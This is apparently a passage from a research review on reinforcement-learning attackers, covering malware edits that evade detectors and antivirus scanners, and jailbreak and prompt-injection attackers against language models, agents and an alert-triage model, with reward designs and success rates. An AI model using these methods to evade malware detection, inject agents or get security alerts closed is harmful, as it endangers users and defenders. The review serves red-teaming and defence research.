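This attacker received only labels from the detector, but it also observed 2,350 numbers describing the file, the same features that the detector used. Anderson and colleagues chose these features for convenience and expected them to make the results better than a real attacker could achieve. They call an attack "white-box" if the attacker can see the detector's score, which is not how most image papers use the term.

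Two of the ten evasive files that the team checked from the mixed collection no longer ran properly, so they would have been useless in practice. If the same share of evasive files failed across the whole collection, the useful success rate would be about 19% instead of 24%. Random edits presumably break programs too, so this affects the absolute rates more than the comparison with random edits.

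The study is now mainly of historical interest, but Song and colleagues later got a similar result to its comparison with random edits. They ran the same software against two research detectors and again found almost identical success rates with and without reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding only the edits that matter

Song and colleagues' own attacker learned much more from the same kind of verdict. It is a multi-armed bandit, like the simple learner that did well in the port-scan experiment, and it estimates how likely each edit is to help, regardless of the edits before it. It also treats an edit and its content as one unit, so once a piece of added data works, the attacker can reuse it on other files.

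For each edit, the attacker keeps two counts, α and β, which both start at 1. It adds 1 to α when the edit proves essential to a success and 1 to β when it doesn't help. Before each choice, it draws a random number for every edit from a beta distribution with that edit's counts, and picks the edit with the highest number. Suppose one edit has helped 3 times and failed 9 times, so that α = 4 and β = 10. Its draws average 4/14 ≈ 0.29. A new edit, with both counts at 1, is equally likely to draw any number between 0 and 1, so the attacker would pick it over the first edit about 71% of the time. If the new edit keeps failing, its draws tend to fall and the attacker returns to edits with a better record.

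After each success, the attacker removes the edits one at a time and checks the verdict again. If the file still evades the detector without an edit, that edit was unnecessary and gets no credit for the success. The attacker also tries to replace the remaining edits with smaller ones. Usually only one or two edits are essential.

The check uses extra queries. After a success with six edits, the attacker needs at least six more queries to find out which edits mattered. The published algorithm's limit on attempts doesn't include these queries, so a fair comparison with other attackers would have to count them.

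The bandit got 97.7% of 5,000 malware files past MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and 74.4% past EMBER, a detector made of decision trees. A genetic algorithm that also used only verdicts reached 63.6% and 50.0%. When that algorithm was also given scores, its success rates were similar and sometimes lower, another case in which extra information did not help an attack.

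The attackers in this comparison had different edits to choose from, so Song and colleagues ran a second test that gave them all the same edits. The bandit still did far better than random choices on the research detectors. A more elaborate method, which searches through sequences of edits, barely improved on random choices. The bandit's advantage must therefore come largely from how it learns and reuses content.

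Song and colleagues also rewrote most of the edits after finding that the earlier software often damaged programs. In a test on 50 malware files, 96% of programs behaved as before after one of the new edits, compared with 37% for the older versions. Failures still add up over a long attack. If they were independent, about 93% of programs would still work after two edits and 70% after ten. Removing unnecessary edits therefore helps keep the program working, in addition to helping assign the reward.

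### From research detectors to antivirus products

The bandit was less successful against the static scanners of the three commercial products, which examine a file without running it. It got 32% to 48% of 1,000 files past them. On two of the products, it beat random edits by 8 to 9 percentage points. The standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the choice of files is unlikely to explain it. On the third product, the bandit led early but random edits eventually caught up, so learning mainly saved time.

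The learning method can greatly affect how often a malware attacker succeeds. *MERLIN* (2022) reports that a deep Q-network evaded a commercial antivirus product 30% of the time, while REINFORCE, a simpler method that adjusts the policy directly, did so 70% of the time. Against EMBER, a research detector, using REINFORCE instead of the deep Q-network raised the rate only from 67% to 74%. Comparing two attackers on a research detector can therefore give little idea of how they would compare on a commercial product.

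Practising only on a research detector may not help an attacker much against a commercial product either. Song and colleagues found that over 80% of the files that evaded one research detector also evaded the other, but fewer than 7% carried over between research detectors and commercial products. They infer from the successful edits that the products also check for exact patterns, which a machine-learning surrogate would not reproduce.

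Anderson and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result for attackers when they uploaded altered files to VirusTotal, a website that checks each file with dozens of scanners. For the mixed collection, the RL attacker's edits reduced the median number of scanners that flagged a file from 54 out of 65 to 26. But random edits reduced it to 16, and they also led to fewer detections than the RL attacker's edits in two of the other three collections, so what the policy had learned gave it no overall advantage against other detectors.

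To evade a product, malware must also get past more than its static scanner. Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware files and ran those that had evaded the scanners. Two products stopped the ransomware once it was running. The third let all 30 samples encrypt the computer's files when it was offline, but detected all of them when it could consult the vendor's online service. A success rate measured on the scanner alone therefore overstates the danger to most users, although the later checks can also fail, as the offline result shows.

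These tests used free versions of the products on Windows 7, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the same products would perform today. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on a detector in active use. The attack uses gradients to find the most promising positions in a file, then tries several changes there. Trying more changes at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradients had already identified the positions that mattered.

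The same paper considers an attacker without gradients, who would pick changes at random and keep the best. This is close to the hill climbing that gave Domico and colleagues' attacker most of its success before any training. This method requires scores, so an attacker who sees only a verdict has to learn from successes instead, as Song and colleagues' bandit does.

### Retraining the detector on evasive files

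The files that an RL attacker produces can also serve as training data for the detector. Anderson and colleagues added 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the detector's 100,000 training files and retrained the detector. The attacker's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%.

On 200 files, that is a fall from about 24 successes to 16, which could be partly luck. Anderson and colleagues also tested the new detector against the old attacker without retraining the attacker. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' experiments on images showed how much an attacker can recover by retraining, so the lasting benefit may be smaller than 4 points.

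The retrained detector may also have learned to flag traces of the software that Anderson and colleagues used to edit the files, such as unusual names for parts of a program, instead of recognising malicious files. If so, an attacker could evade it by using different editing software, and harmless programs that contain the same traces might set off false alarms.

Commercial vendors face a version of this problem because many retrain on files that people upload to VirusTotal. Song and colleagues kept their altered files off the website because they worried that the files could corrupt the vendors' models.

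## Tests on language models and agents

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do things like send emails or browse the web. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider puts in something the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

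The attacker in these tests is usually a language model too. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) define the attacker's state as its goal, the user's task and the text written so far. Each action adds one token, and the episode ends when the text is complete and the victim has read it. An attacker that writes 50 tokens therefore makes 50 choices and gets one reward for all of them.

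### What comes back from a language model

| Access level | What the attacker sees | Closest level for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the attack worked | Label-only |
| Visible reply | The text the model writes for its user | Label-only, but with much more information |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write each token | Score, or top-k if the service lists only the likeliest tokens |
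| Reasoning and tool traces | The model's working notes and every action it takes | None |
| Weights | Everything above, and gradients | White-box |

An attacker's position affects what they can observe. Someone attempting a jailbreak is the user and can read the model's reply. Someone who hides instructions in an email normally can't, because the reply goes to the email's recipient, but they may be able to tell whether the agent followed the instructions.

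*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of model access: white-box access, access to output scores, and access to the final output alone. The third level includes both generated text and single class labels, although text can give the attacker far more information. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 100 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 1,660 bits, compared with 5.4 bits for a traffic-sign label.

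Most of those bits are useless to an attacker, but some are not. A flat refusal, an answer to half the request and an answer to a misunderstood request are all failures, but each suggests a different next attempt. An attacker that is a language model can read the reply and revise its text accordingly.

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward to update the attacker's weights. Whether a reply is harmful depends on its meaning, which a simple rule can't measure reliably, so researchers usually have a separate language model judge it. *PISmith* (2026), which tests defences against prompt injection, uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge that answers only yes or no. When the attacker's goal is to make an agent take an action, an ordinary program can sometimes check whether the attack succeeded. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, automatically checks whether the agent carried out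 the injected task.

### Learning from yes or no

Most RL attackers on language models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of texts for the same task, and GRPO compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely. If one text in a group of eight succeeds and gets a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.5, and each failure's is about −0.35. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. For an attacker that succeeds 1% of the time, this would happen in about 92% of groups (0.99⁸).

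In GRPO, a bigger reward for success doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels it. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a defender with GRPO and found that making one penalty five times as large changed nothing in groups with only two levels of reward.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, a different team from the one that attacked graphs, nevertheless trained an effective attacker with a yes/no reward. Their attacker and defender are both versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, and they train in turns. The attacker receives an image and writes a request to go with it. Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety model, then judges the defender's reply. The attacker's reward is

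(1 if the reply is unsafe, otherwise 0) × (1 if the attacker used the required format, otherwise 0).

The format requires the attacker to write out its reasoning before the request. Because the reward is a product, an attack that works but breaks the format receives zero reward. Anyone who can read the victim's replies could compute this reward, but the learner receives only one yes/no answer per attempt.

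To test the attacker, the team had it rewrite a collection of known jailbreak prompts and tried the results on the original Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 19% |
| Rewritten by the untrained attacker | 0.8% |
| Rewritten after one round of training | 34% |
| After two rounds | 40% |
| After three rounds | 55% |

Before training, the attacker's rewrites ruined most of the prompts, so training accounts for nearly all of its success. To make the reward less sparse, the first training steps used the original model, which had no extra safety training, so the attacker succeeded more often. An outsider could do the same only if the developer had released an earlier, weaker version of the victim.

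Dai and colleagues report that without this preparation, 9.3% of the prompts in the original collection succeeded against the final defender, compared with 0.6% for the full method. But that test also removed the defender's own preparatory training, so it doesn't show how much the attacker's preparation contributed to the difference.

### Ranking the failures

Chen and colleagues deal with groups in which every attempt fails by ranking the failures. Their attacker, AutoInject, keeps the best text it has found so far. A second language model compares each new text with it and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. The reward is

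α × (attack succeeded) + β × (user's task completed) + γ × (probability that the new text is better).

The weight γ changes during training so that the comparison guides the attacker early but doesn't outweigh real success later. The comparison needs no information from the victim, much like a reward shaped with a surrogate model's confidence.

The second model's scores may also steer the attacker wrongly. If four failed texts score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, GRPO gives them the same advantages as scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. When no text succeeds, tiny differences in these scores therefore count as much as large ones, even if they are noise.

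The other two terms require different kinds of access. An attacker who tries to make an agent send an email can see whether it arrives. Finding out whether the agent also finished the user's task is harder. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic mainly for developers running their own tests and for attackers practising in an environment they control.

On AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best of six fixed templates written by people. Against GPT-5 nano, the rates were 11% and 2%. AutoInject could make up to 260 attempts per case, while the templates don't adapt, so the gap reflects both learning and repeated attempts. These are small models from 2025, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

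Others have since used the comparison reward to test defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each model and shows each attacker its best earlier text for the same case. Each trained attacker then makes eight attempts on each of 108 new cases and 100 cases from its training. The paper treats the training cases as the tougher test for the model, since the attacker has already practised on them.

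### Rewards based on the victim's probabilities

An attacker that can see token probabilities has a more direct measure of progress. It picks a text it wants the victim to write and checks how likely the victim is to write it. The usual measure is perplexity. For a target of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

and a lower value means that the victim is more likely to write the target.

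Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.04 and the perplexity is about 2.9. If a change to the attacker's text raises the first probability to 0.2, the perplexity falls to about 2.3. The victim may refuse both times, because another first token is still more likely, but the drop in perplexity shows that the change helped. An attacker that sees only the two refusals can't compute this reward. A list of the most likely tokens wouldn't always be enough either, because it may omit the target's tokens.

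Nasr and colleagues used rewards of this kind to test whether defences withstand attackers who adapt to them. They attacked 12 published defences and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each one. They used reinforcement learning on four:

| Defence | How it works | What the attacker's score measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | Perplexity of a harmful target text, plus a safety classifier's score | 98% success |
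| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | The same | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions inside data | Perplexity of a target phrase | Success in every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a second model from repeating a secret key | Perplexity of the target text and of the secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's tasks |

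The last result is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, not an attack success rate. The attacker had to get a sentiment classifier to detect spam instead, or a spam detector to classify sentiment. The accuracy was about the same as without a defence.

All four scores use the victim's probabilities, so the results belong under score access, even though Nasr and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as especially appealing when an attacker sees only outputs. The attacker also had the advantage of reading the victim's replies and the section of each defence's paper that explains the method. It had 32 sessions per case, with five rounds in each to revise its text, for a total of 160 attempts. For Data Sentinel, the score depended on how likely the second model was to repeat the secret key, which the defence is designed to hide from attackers.

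These advantages suit the purpose of the tests. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, and they say they were not studying how hard it is. Against many of the defences, fixed lists of attacks had success rates near zero in earlier reports. The new results show that such figures are misleading, but they don't show how well an attacker who sees only replies would have done.

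The same caution applies to SecTOW's defender. After three rounds of training, it complied with at most 3% of the prompts in each of four safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts, and a new attacker trained against the finished defender might succeed much more often.

### High scores without success

A graded score can reward attacks that don't test the defence. In one setup for StruQ, the attacker could choose both the target phrase and the text around it. Nasr and colleagues found that the attacker quickly learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This scored highly because the victim became very likely to write the phrase, but it didn't show whether the defence could stop a real injection. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

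Yes/no rewards have a similar weakness, because a judge model can make mistakes that an attacker learns to exploit. Even with a perfect judge, the attacker may settle on one trick and repeat it. SecTOW therefore measures the diversity of the attacker's requests and stops training when diversity has fallen by 10%. Without that check, the attacker still earned high rewards, but its requests were poor training material. A defender trained on them complied with 37% of the prompts in one benchmark, compared with 3% for the full method.

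Probabilities from the victim are also less useful when the attacker wants the victim to take a specific action. To make an agent send an email, the attacker needs the right tool, address and content, and Chen and colleagues point out that a victim can become more compliant without getting any closer to that exact action. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked agents with a search method that doesn't use reinforcement learning, also found probabilities unhelpful. A yes-or-no success signal didn't help much either, because it reduced the search to guessing. They instead had a critic model read the victim's output, comment on each attempt and rate it from 1 to 10.

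### Why weights help less with text

Unlike an image, text can't be changed by tiny amounts. The gradient describes the effect of slightly shifting the numbers that represent a token, but the attacker can only replace the whole token, which can have a very different effect.

GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, uses the gradient only to suggest token replacements, then tests them. According to Nasr and colleagues, it typically takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token text. In their tests against the RPO defense, GCG succeeded 96% of the time and the RL attacker 98%. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself.

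Chen and colleagues also report that AutoInject did better than GCG on AgentDojo, although AutoInject does not use the victim model's weights. An attacker with the weights could run AutoInject too, so the result shows only that GCG makes poor use of the weights.

### An attacker that reads the victim's reasoning

A developer can give its own attacker information that outsiders never get. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. It can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's complete reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft and can repeat the process several times before choosing a final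 version.

The record should be most useful in long tasks. If an agent takes 100 steps and the attack fails, the record, unlike a verdict, shows whether the agent overlooked the injected text, recognised it as an attack, or started to follow it and then stopped. OpenAI reports that its attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

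OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outside users. It claims that access to this reasoning gives its internal attacker an "asymmetric advantage" that makes the attacker more likely to find weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI used the attacks this attacker found to train a new version of the agent, and had already released it to all Atlas users by the time it published the post.

The claim is plausible, because the simulated football attackers learned much faster when they could read their victim's activations. But OpenAI gives no success rates and no comparison with an attacker that sees only verdicts or actions, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The finished email works without access to the agent's reasoning, so an outsider could discover it by trial and error. Outsiders might also find weaknesses that the internal attacker missed, even if the internal attacker learns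 faster.

### How far an untrained attacker gets

Canale tested an attacker in a simulation of a large company's computer systems. The victim is a language model that reads security alerts and either closes them as harmless or passes them to a human analyst. The attacker is also a language model, with no training for the task. It writes text for fields that a real intruder could control, such as the stated reason for using an emergency privilege. It sees only the victim's verdict and tries again after a failure.

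One victim, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed 19 of 46 real attacks without any added text. The attacker worked on the other 27:

| Victim | Cases attacked | Closed after 1 attempt | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 27 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 24 | 17% | 17% | Not tested |

The texts that worked were plausible explanations for the suspicious activity. In a separate test, fixed texts that simply told the model to treat the alert as harmless hardly ever worked.

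It isn't clear how much the attacker learned from the verdicts. If each attempt had a 22% chance of success in every case, eight attempts would have succeeded in 87% of cases. The actual figure of 56% suggests that some cases were much harder than others. Some successes may also have been luck. In the test with fixed texts, Canale puts the background rate of changed verdicts at about 10%. If any added text had a 10% chance of getting an alert closed, eight attempts would succeed in 57% of cases without any learning. The first attempts succeeded more often, at 22%, but that is only six of 27 cases. A comparison with irrelevant text would help settle the question.

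For flash-lite, training could raise the eight-attempt success rate by at most 44 percentage points. The attacker failed on 78% of first attempts, so training has more room to improve the first-attempt rate, and that improvement may matter more in practice. Most attempts led the victim to call the activity malicious, so an intruder who needs eight attempts is likely to trigger an alert.

An attacker has more room to improve through training against Gemini 4, but would find it harder to learn from. Attacks succeeded on the first attempt in four of the 24 cases and failed in the other 20 even after three more attempts. An attacker trained only on verdicts would at first get nearly all its rewards from cases it could already win. Practising on another model might help. Canale reused texts written against the two Gemini models on a small model trained for this job. The small model closed 11 of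 34 attacks if the attacker could pick the best text for each, compared with 5 without added text.

The attacker's ability before training also matters. SecTOW's attacker was almost useless at first, so training helped it greatly, whereas Canale's was a capable general-purpose model that could already write convincing explanations. A trained attacker's success rate therefore means little without the same model's rate before training, measured over the same number of attempts.

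An attacker can also deceive the model and still be detected. When a fixed rule let flash-lite close an alert only if it was very confident and the estimated risk was not too high, the attacker's success rate after eight attempts fell from 56% to 30%. In Canale's complete system, where other alerts could reveal the same intrusion, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and hid none. It got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert twice, but each time another alert remained.

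### What no experiment has yet isolated

A limited search found no 2026 experiment that trains the same attacker against the same language model several times and changes only what the attacker can see. *PISmith* gives three RL attackers the same instructions so that their training methods can be compared. Chen and colleagues rebuilt a rival search method so that it had the same access as their own attacker. Both studies compare different attackers under equal conditions, whereas the traffic-sign experiment varied one attacker's access.

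In a test of one of their search attacks, Nasr and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge of the defence, not its access to the victim's output. The defence, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of an injection. The attack succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how MELON works, because it could then write text that had different effects in the two runs.

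Their contest for human attackers shows how easily access can confuse such comparisons. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 test scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries. But many people worked on each scenario, and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. The participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an outsider attacking a real service might not be able to do.
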